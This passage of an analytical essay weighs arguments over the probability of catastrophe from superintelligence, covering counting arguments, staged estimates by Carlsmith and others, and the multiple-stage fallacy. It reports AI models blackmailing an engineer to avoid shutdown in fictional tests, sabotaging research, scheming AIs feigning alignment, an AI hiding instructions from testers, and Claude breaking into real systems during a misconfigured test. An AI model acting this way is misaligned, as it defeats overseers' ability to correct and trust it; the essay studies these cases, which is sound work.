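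But an endpoint is easy to predict only if you know what drives things there and that nothing will interfere. People understand why ice melts, have seen it happen many times, and know that the glass isn't in a freezer. Stockfish also has a long record of winning. Superintelligence has no record, so the confidence has to come entirely from the argument about goals and control.

People may also interfere. Kraus complains that the world around Sable hardly reacts to anything. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus writes that in reality, the years before superintelligence could bring job losses, scams and attacks that alarm the public and lead to regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". They could add that if people responded strongly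 enough, nobody would build superintelligence, and their conditional claim would be unaffected. But weaker responses, such as slower development and much better testing, would leave the claim unaffected only if no amount of testing with roughly present methods would be enough.

### Eight purple whales

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the odds of AI going well needn't be near even just because people can tell many hopeful stories about it and many frightening ones. They imagine somebody who predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales in the world, all of them purple. An inventive writer could fill one book with stories in which this happens and another with stories in which it doesn't, but nobody would conclude that the chance is about half.

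Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the number of stories leading to an outcome doesn't show how likely it is, because people can make up stories about anything. They doubt the prediction about whales because it is so specific that it will come true only if something powerful is steering towards it. They think a future in which a superintelligence keeps people alive and well is just as specific, and that each hopeful story relies on events following one narrow path. They repeatedly answer such stories by saying that things could go many other ways. MIRI makes the same point with a lottery ticket, which either wins or loses but doesn't have a 50% chance of winning.

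The whale example works as a warning against splitting the difference, but it differs from AI development in that nobody is trying to bring about eight purple whales, while thousands of people are trying to make AIs that treat humans well. People can reliably produce very specific outcomes when they have enough control. A field of wheat in straight rows is a very specific arrangement compared with everything that could grow there, and farmers produce it every year. Whether good outcomes from AI can be produced in the same way depends on how much control developers have. Yudkowsky and Soares have other arguments for thinking that developers have very little, but the whale example doesn't strengthen them.

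### From counting goals to probabilities

Critics call an inference from "few goals are good" to "a good result is improbable" a counting argument. Its weakness is easiest to see in symbols. Let p(g) be the probability that training gives an AI the goal g. The probability of a good goal is the sum of p(g) over all the good ones:

P(good) = Σ p(g), for every good goal g

The chance of getting a good goal equals the share of goals that are good only if all goals are equally likely. Suppose there are a million possible goals, ten of them good. If training favours none of them, the chance of a good one is ten in a million. If training makes each good goal 100,000 times as likely as each bad one, the chance is about 50%, and if it makes them a million times as likely, about 91%. The argument therefore depends on the weighting that training actually gives to the possible goals, which mathematicians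 call a measure, and not just on how many goals are bad.

Giving every goal equal weight when nothing else is known doesn't settle the odds, because a "random" goal is undefined until somebody specifies how the goal is chosen. A LessWrong post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line from one point of the circle to another. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? Choosing the two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point on a radius, and drawing the line through it at a right angle, gives 1/2. Choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. Each method treats a different feature of the line as equally likely to take any value, so the answer depends on how the line is drawn.

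A commenter objected that nearly every way of measuring the possibilities would give friendly goals a tiny share, unless somebody deliberately built them in. The post's writer replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that favours AIs that don't kill people. The two disagreed less than it seemed. The writer accepted that counting the possibilities gives some evidence, and the commenter's rough guesses rose from astronomically bad odds for a random network to about 20% for one that had learned from human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. Somebody can start from the counting argument and still arrive at even odds, because the odds depend mostly on what training does.

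Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tried the same reasoning on a case with a known answer. They were responding to an argument about scheming, set out by the safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to seize power. It could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, so there seem to be far more possible schemers than honest AIs. Belrose and Pope point out that there are also far more networks that memorise their training examples than networks that learn the general rule. In their example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible questions, each with 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to answer the whole set has more than 430 million digits. Almost all the ways that fit the 992 examples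 get nearly every other sum wrong. By the counting argument, training should almost never produce a network that can add, but it does.

Bad networks are possible. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made networks that scored almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of these were close neighbours of the good networks, yet ordinary training did not produce them. Belrose and Pope also think a network learns many habits that apply in different circumstances, and that people describe the resulting behaviour as having a goal. They reject the idea that an AI has a separate slot for a goal, which training might fill with anything. If they are right, the best guide to what an AI will do is the behaviour in its training data.

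Their parody shows that a count alone proves nothing about a trained network, but not that training will favour good goals as reliably as it favours correct addition. Only one natural rule fits a long list of correct sums, while several fit a record of an AI behaving well. These include "do what people want" and "do what graders will approve of", which could lead to very different behaviour in a superintelligence. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 with a simple video game. They trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but that goal was close to the right one rather than a random draw from all the goals an AI could have.

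Some defenders of the pessimistic view also reply that researchers once did expect large networks to memorise, and avoided this only after much work on better methods. With superintelligence, researchers might not have the time or the failures to learn from. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the gap between before and after superintelligence, not on the number of bad goals.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges argues that MIRI's case has always been a counting argument, and likens it to the creationist claim that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Gyges cites a 2008 essay on the vast number of possible minds, and a later statement that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match people's, however developers train it. Gyges thinks this argument does not account for the fact that developers train AIs on human writing, for human purposes, and that each new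 system resembles the one before.

The charge is partly right, but the case rests on more than a count. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* explicitly states a premise that would make the count work, that AI research is on track to produce things more like random plans than like the plans of very clever humans. Its reason is that a system can imitate people without being like them, just as a weather model doesn't have to be a cloud. MIRI also uses the example of evolution to suggest how training goes wrong, by instilling stand-ins for the intended goal. But Kraus notes that evolution had no engineers who could stop it, run tests and make changes, and a long critique called *unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the analogy is used in place of evidence. The count does establish that a good outcome won't happen by luck. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly training can favour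 one.

### Models that mostly do as people ask

By 2023 models such as GPT-4 generally did what their users meant, didn't resist being switched off and pursued no long-term plans of their own. Some critics argued that many people had expected such behaviour to be hard to achieve in a general AI, and that those people should now think alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

Pessimists usually replied first that nobody had doubted an AI would understand human wishes, only that it would care about them. The critics answered that their argument was about the models' behaviour, and that the models acted on human wishes as well as understanding them. A better reply was that pessimists had always predicted good behaviour from weak AIs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a future in which AIs become safer as they become smarter, until one is capable enough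 to turn on its makers. The critics said this would require GPT-4 to be pretending, and that it plainly wasn't. But Bostrom's warning didn't depend on pretence. An AI that really is trying to make its sponsor happy may do ordinary helpful things until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

The defenders also pointed out that the models of the time could hardly act on their own, so they weren't the kind of AI anybody had warned about. One defender thought it was good news that AIs had learned about the world before learning to act in it, because this gave researchers more time to study them, but still kept a p(doom) above 50%. A critic in the same discussion predicted that over the next few years models would become much more independent and remain about as willing to accept correction. Models now act on their own for long stretches, so the newer evidence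 is more relevant than anything available in 2023.

### The evidence from 2026

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this out of its models. The researchers worked mostly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured how often a model committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime when it had the opportunity.

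They first tried to fix this by training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar bait, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its refusal in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%. They also trained it on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which was not itself tempted, gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the refusals, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

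The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The team also found that such improvements survived later reinforcement learning.

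These results bear on how much control developers have over an AI's goals. Practice at advising other people changed what the AI did when it was tempted itself. That would be surprising if training picked more or less at random among all the goals that fit the examples, and it suggests that a fairly general disposition can carry over from one setting to another, as moderates hope. But the failure of the first remedy is what MIRI would predict. Training on close copies of the test improved the score without improving behaviour on separate audits, so a less careful company might have thought the problem solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example from outside the laboratory. Anthropic had trained it on similar bait, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

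Kutasov and colleagues don't treat their success as decisive either. They write that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem, and that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. They experimented mainly on models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku classes. The company has also used the methods on every model released since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and they say they don't yet know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. MIRI's doubts are about whether methods that work on AIs people can safely test will also work on AIs they can't.

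AI models have also caused trouble outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million isn't the failure rate, since Claude presumably had no chance to do anything similar in most of those transcripts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. An AI that believes it is in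 an exercise may attack a real target without any bad intention, so these cases are weak evidence about what Claude wants, but better evidence that developers can lose track of what a capable AI is doing.

The most relevant assessment of how far present models can be trusted is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In it the company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. None of the four claims it offers in support is as strong as that conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the company's own alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", and two arguments based on what is known about training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Weaker evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if it wouldn't all fail for the same reason. An AI that knew when it was being tested could undermine several of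 the claims at once, and Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. It also lists the possibility that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, which is a milder version of the gap between before and after.

Three researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic is right and the risk of catastrophe from its present models is low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models can do, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They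 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

Moderates can cite this review as evidence that outsiders looked at some of the most capable models in the world and judged them safe for now. MIRI can respond that the models are safe because they are weak, and that this protection will disappear as they improve. Neither reading shows whether a superintelligence would be misaligned. The review mainly shows that evaluators don't yet have tests good enough to determine whether an AI is misaligned, even when it is still on the safe side of the gap.

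A sceptic might object that the pessimists let no test result count against them. MIRI cites an Anthropic experiment from 2024, in which an AI kept secret instructions hidden from its testers, as a sign of worse to come, but it doesn't accept good behaviour in tests as a sign that things will go well. There is some justification for this. A bridge that collapses under a bicycle will not carry a lorry, but holding the bicycle doesn't show that it will. Still, engineers who strengthen a bridge after each collapse and test it with heavier and heavier loads learn something about whether it will carry a lorry. The work on blackmail was a small repair of that kind, and it carried over to situations outside the training examples. Someone who started at 95% should probably lower their estimate a little in response. How far depends mostly on how much more capable they expect superintelligence to be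 than any AI that engineers can test first.

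## How do others get 3% or 20% from the same considerations?

Moderate estimates often come from splitting the path to catastrophe into stages, estimating how likely each stage is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, uses five stages and puts doom from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that somebody will very probably build superintelligence, and that a misaligned one could probably kill everyone. His estimate is low because he sees several points where the process might stop.

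### Five stages to 2.6%

| What has to happen | Chance, given the rows above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near miss leads to a shutdown | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

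He told Harms that the 90% covers any time up to the very distant future. The other 10% includes a global ban and a world in which AI never gets much beyond chatbots. He thinks that rewarding good behaviour in training will probably be enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment. If it isn't, he expects researchers to test models in many environments, read their reasoning, build lie detectors for them and get weaker AIs to help.

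By a near miss he means, for example, a failed attempt to take over the world or a scheme that kills a lot of people. He would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to unstoppable with nothing in between, and he cites the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl as a sign of how people would react. As for the last row, killing everyone might take experiments that an AI couldn't hide, or a technology that doesn't exist. He first put that row at 70%, then raised it to 80% when he learned that an advanced AI might be able to run on a personal computer. This substantially changed his view of how dangerous a rogue AI would be, but it raised the total only from about 2.3% to 2.6%.

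The total changes much more when every row changes at once. Bentham's Bulldog points out that 90% at each of five stages gives a total of 0.9⁵, or 59%, and that 80% at each gives 33%. A total above 90% requires about 98% at every stage. He takes this as a reason not to be nearly certain of doom.

However, someone can get from 3% to 20% without extreme opinions. Suppose they think ordinary training has a 70% chance of failing instead of 30%, and that if it fails, better methods also have a 70% chance of failing. With the other rows unchanged, the total is 14%. If they also think a near miss would lead to a shutdown only 40% of the time, the total rises to 21%.

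The 2.6% also accounts for the chances that nobody builds superintelligence or that there is a shutdown, both of which MIRI's conditional claims exclude. Without those two rows, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, so the different conditions explain only a small part of the disagreement. Harms objects in particular to treating a possible ban as a reason for a low p(doom), because MIRI is asking for a ban.

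In addition to the 2.6%, Bentham's Bulldog puts about 8% on people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so his total for AI is about 10%. Harms adds routes that neither figure clearly covers. One power-hungry AI might hold humanity hostage with a terrible weapon even if nearly all the others were aligned, or people might gradually lose their influence because they couldn't compete. There may also be routes that nobody has thought of. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of one route to catastrophe, which is the total probability of catastrophe only if there are no other routes.

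### Carlsmith, Christiano and a blogger who changed his mind

Joe Carlsmith wrote the best-known staged estimate in 2021, as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety. He multiplied six probabilities to estimate the chance that AI would seek power against its makers' wishes and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and got about 5%. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, notes that a year later he had raised this to more than 10%.

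Other people reviewed the report and gave their own estimates for the same six stages. The table shows Carlsmith's original figures beside those of three reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Stage, given the earlier ones | Aschenbrenner | Carlsmith | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies can build capable, planning AI by 2070 | 25% | 65% | 65% | 77% |
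| They have strong incentives to | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks useful | 40% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Some misaligned AI does enormous damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| The damage grows until humanity loses power | 20% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 50% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | 65% |

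So splitting the question into stages doesn't by itself produce a moderate number. These four people used the same stages and got answers more than a hundredfold apart, and another reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, got 0.00002%. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. One of his objections to the report was that multiplying stages tends to give too low an answer.

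Carlsmith's 5% is also out of date. Companies are now competing to build AI agents, so many people would treat the first two rows as nearly certain. Setting both to 100% and keeping his other four numbers gives 9.9%, so his estimate could have nearly doubled without any change in his views on alignment.

In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated the risk by adding the probabilities of separate bad outcomes. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, 15% by AI systems that humans build and 7% by smarter systems that those AIs build later. He added 9% for most humans dying for some other reason, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for humanity ruining its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. The total is a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI that can replace human labour. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die in that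 period, including 11 percentage points from a takeover. A journalist could accurately report his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcomes count as doom. Christiano warned that the numbers were rough guesses, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano also put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected. If the neglect continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover perhaps 80 to 90% likely, which is close to MIRI's number, though he doubted that the scenario was fully coherent. He and MIRI disagree mainly about how much ordinary effort helps, including the effort of companies that simply want a good product. He thought it would prevent most takeovers by the AIs that humans build, while MIRI thinks it would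 prevent almost none with present methods. His September 2026 warning about losing control is also conditional, so it doesn't necessarily revise the 22%.

A recent staged estimate shows how much the result can depend on adjustments made after the probabilities are multiplied. In June 2025 Liam, who writes a blog called The LimeStack, published a p(doom) of 3.38%. It rose to 8% during a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, according to Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. By the following year it was 17.42%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), Liam lists eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", and argues that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. His probabilities for these claims imply a 42% chance of doom, up from about 37.5% the year before.

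He then takes a weighted average with the median view of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%. He gives them a weight of 60%, which he calls largely arbitrary:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

In 2025 he had instead cut his own figure to less than a tenth, partly because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. He now considers that a mistake. Applying the new method to the old 37.5%, with the same forecasters' figure, would have given about 15.5%. So of the fourteen percentage points by which his estimate rose, about twelve come from a change in whom he trusts and the other two from changing his mind about AI.

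### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is unreliable, and he named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

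*Multiple stage fallacy* says a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015, and that Silver's more likely mistake was giving Trump only even odds in the late stages. A candidate who has survived four rounds he was expected to lose is probably stronger than anyone thought. To estimate the fifth round in advance, a forecaster has to imagine already knowing this, which people find hard. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never needed to pass Silver's last stage. And people tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to.

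Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defended the method. Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death, would lead to their revival. Kaufman answered that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He also said he hadn't been looking for reasons to say no, since he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row. But businesses routinely estimate in stages how many people who see an advertisement will end up buying, and he thinks they do much better than they would by guessing the total. He also argued that two bad examples don't show that a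 method usually fails.

Soares applied the criticism to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his review of Carlsmith's report. If somebody tries to sound reasonably uncertain at each of n stages, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had presented his argument in both forms, and his 5% lies between these two figures, so Soares suspected that it owed more to the number of stages than to anything about AI. Soares's own estimates for the three-stage version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which give 77%. He got 69% with the six-stage version, and took the drop as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

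Carlsmith did not think three stages were too many. Somebody has to build the AI, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail to solve it. A reasonable person can doubt each of these separately. He also said that he gave more weight than Soares to hopeful possibilities at several points, and that these differences added up.

Yudkowsky returned to Carlsmith's 5% in a 2025 discussion of *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, mocking it for including only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. Another participant pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The same participant agreed with him that the report commits the fallacy by treating an optional stage as necessary, since an AI takeover could happen even without those incentives.

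Harms makes the same charges against Bentham's Bulldog. He particularly dislikes taking an outside view of each stage, meaning a cautious estimate that doesn't depend on a detailed picture of the case. To show how this can go wrong, he imagines somebody who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century. Every year looks safe, but the chance of dying at some point is 63%. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and that people also make the opposite mistake of accepting a long story without multiplying the chances of its parts.

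Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, in a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them does. An intuitive estimate of catastrophe is therefore probably too high if catastrophe needs five separate failures, and probably too low if any one of the five would be enough. In the first case, estimating in stages will help.

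### Hard worlds and easy worlds

The multiplication itself is not in dispute. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule of probability, and with the right conditional probabilities it gives the right answer for any number of stages. Any mistake in a staged estimate must come from the numbers put into it, or from using the result as if no other path led to catastrophe.

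Suppose nobody knows whether alignment is hard or easy, and each has a 50% chance. If it is hard, each of five stages goes wrong 95% of the time. If it is easy, each goes wrong 50% of the time. The chance that all five go wrong is 0.95⁵, or 77%, in the hard case and 0.5⁵, or 3%, in the easy one, which averages to 40%. Someone who looks at each stage separately will correctly put its chance of going wrong at 72.5%, but multiplying the five chances together gives 0.725⁵, or 20%, which is half the correct answer.

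The chain rule does give 40% if the estimator learns from each failure before multiplying in the probability of the next. The first stage goes wrong with a probability of 72.5%. Once it has, the world is more likely to be a hard one, so the probability rises to 79.5% for the second stage, then to 85.2%, 89.3% and 91.8% for the remaining three. The 91.8% would sound overconfident to somebody who hadn't followed the steps, so people trying to be modest tend to put it too low.

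Bentham's Bulldog says that his numbers already allow for this. He gives ordinary training a 70% chance of preventing disaster and, if it fails, gives better methods a 70% chance too. But if ordinary training failed, that would be evidence that alignment is hard. Giving both the same chance makes sense only if the better methods are good enough to offset that evidence. He may believe they are, but he doesn't explain why.

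How closely the stages depend on one another is an empirical question, and Carlsmith thinks answering it takes some taste. It is reasonable to multiply the chances that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, because these are separate coincidences. Where something connects the stages, he would rather name it and estimate it directly. For example, Trump's skill as a campaigner could have been its own stage. For AI, he suggests that the connecting factor might be very fast progress, general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he sees no reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

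Carlsmith also suggested a much shorter argument, in which a person estimates the chance of AGI by 2070 and then the chance that MIRI is right about what follows. This gives another way to reach 20%. Somebody might think there is a one-in-five chance that MIRI is right and the risk is 95%, and otherwise agree with Bentham's Bulldog that it is about 3%:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.214

This person's 21% comes from thinking that the world is probably fairly safe but may be one in which nearly everything goes wrong, not from thinking that it is moderately dangerous.

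### What if survival needs five things to go right?

The same arithmetic can also produce a high probability of catastrophe. If survival needs five things to go right, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have, the chance of survival is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Someone who gives every stage 70% can therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 17% or 83%, depending on whether they split catastrophe or survival into five stages.

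Soares used this against Carlsmith. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Somebody trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. For instance, people might align an AI in under twenty years, or a mediocre research community might manage if the problem were easy enough.

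Like Yudkowsky, Soares thinks that survival requires a chain of things to go right, and he lists more of them. There has to be some way to use AI to prevent others from building a dangerous one, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, heed warning signs and keep its technology from leaking. Soares calls ruin disjunctive because failure at almost any of these points could be enough to cause it, and he puts its probability at more than 90% within our lifetimes.

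There may also be several ways for some stages in the moderates' calculations to happen. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that AI with scientific and engineering ability could quickly outperform humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical skill. If so, doubting one of these advantages wouldn't lower the estimate much.

But this kind of reasoning can inflate a probability just as easily as stages can shrink one. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, by the blogger TFD, considers an event that could happen in many mutually exclusive ways, so their probabilities add up. Slightly overestimating each one makes the total far too high. If there are ten ways, each with a 3% chance, the true total is 30%, but somebody who gives each one 6%, which still sounds cautious, gets 60%. TFD adds that people rarely write the sum down and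 just say that the case is disjunctive, so nobody can check the numbers.

Dependence between the items on Soares's list also raises the chance of survival. Suppose again that five things must go right and that each has a 70% chance on average, but that this average covers two equally likely kinds of world. In a competent world each has a 95% chance of going right, and in an incompetent one 45%. The chance of survival is then about 40%, instead of the 17% it would be if the five were independent. Soares acknowledges that his list is a toy model, that its items are correlated, and that adding more of them can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His 90% therefore depends much more on his confidence that humanity is incompetent than on the length of the list.

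Soares's main evidence is the pandemic. He calls COVID a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks, and predicted that governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He expects them to fail to act on a warning about AI in the same way. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling but pointed to the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds but doesn't expect one. The AI would have to be capable of killing millions but not everyone, and he thinks AI will pass through that range too quickly.

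Liam thinks that events since then count against a sudden jump from harmless AI to lethal AI. He cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and the interest it aroused among companies and officials. He is now more hopeful that people will get some warning, but still gives them only a 30% chance of catching a misaligned AI in time to stop it. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance that a near miss leads to a shutdown. He had in mind something worse than Chernobyl, so the Hugging Face attack doesn't test his estimate directly.

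## Can anyone be so confident about something that has never happened?

People can agree about how superintelligence would go wrong and still disagree about how confident to be that it will. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI in the early 2010s and later worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith wrote his report. He says that since 2010 his own view has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or be severely disempowered. But he also has a second estimate, which considers similar past cases and partly defers to the many others who have thought about the question. That estimate is more agnostic and hasn't consistently been high enough to count as "probably".

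Muehlhauser was answering a complaint from Yudkowsky about effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They tend to say it is hard to predict whether superintelligence will kill everyone, but the chance is worryingly high and the world isn't prepared. Yudkowsky suspected that they say this largely because of what people can say "in polite company". Muehlhauser thinks the difference comes more from epistemic practice than from manners, by which he means how confident a person can reasonably be about a poorly understood technology that will arrive in poorly understood circumstances.

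Yudkowsky may be right about some people, but his suspicion doesn't fit Muehlhauser well. Muehlhauser states his grim view in public, and he wants people with the even grimmer one to argue for it loudly and repeatedly. Even if someone did choose mild wording out of politeness, that wording could still be accurate.

### One person, two estimates

The gap between Muehlhauser's two estimates is easier to understand with numbers, which he doesn't give. Suppose that a woman's own model of AI puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, and that she would say 15% if she learned that the model was badly wrong. If she gives the model a 50% chance of being right, her overall estimate is:

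0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.525

If she trusts it only 40%, the answer falls to 45%. A small change in how much she trusts her own reasoning takes her from "probably" to "probably not", even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

To reach 95% overall, she would need far more trust in her model. Even if it gave a probability of 99%, she would have to be about 95% sure that it was right. Muehlhauser isn't that confident, but Yudkowsky apparently is.

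The outside view may not deserve so much weight, though, because it also depends on judgement. Someone has to decide which past cases are similar. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against the use of p(doom), asks whether extinction by AI would be a case of new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability. New technologies have never wiped out humanity, for example, but many species have fared badly after a cleverer one arrived. There is no principled way to choose between the descriptions.

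When researchers defer to each other, their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation. If ten researchers each adjust their estimates towards the average of the other nine, their estimates will end up close together even though none of them has found new evidence. Muehlhauser avoids this by reporting both of his estimates, so that readers can see what he concluded for himself.

How much to trust a model also depends on the track record of the person who built it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that at each stage of his career Yudkowsky's work followed from "some dramatic and confident belief about technological trajectories and risks". It concludes that the older beliefs were wrong and that the unresolved ones look overconfident in hindsight. In one reversal, Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the kind of AI that he founded MIRI to hasten.

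That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove much. Yudkowsky changed his mind within about three years, which a stubborn man would not have done, and he was worrying about misaligned AI long before most of the field took it seriously. A comment under *Tim Hua's Shortform* complains that people often say "overconfident" when they only mean "incorrect". A person is overconfident if, say, only six in ten of the things they were 90% sure of turn out to be true. Showing that requires many predictions with probabilities attached, and Yudkowsky's big claims are few and mostly unresolved.

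Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, offers a more general reason for doubt. He told the Clearer Thinking podcast that he has come to think it is fairly easy to notice that almost everyone has been wrong about something, but much harder to form confident, specific and correct beliefs. MIRI may be right that the AI companies have no adequate plan, but it would need to know much more to predict what will happen when they go ahead without one.

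### The case for being sure

Many people have a simpler objection to MIRI. They feel that this sort of argument can't justify that much confidence about something that has never happened. MIRI's defenders give two replies.

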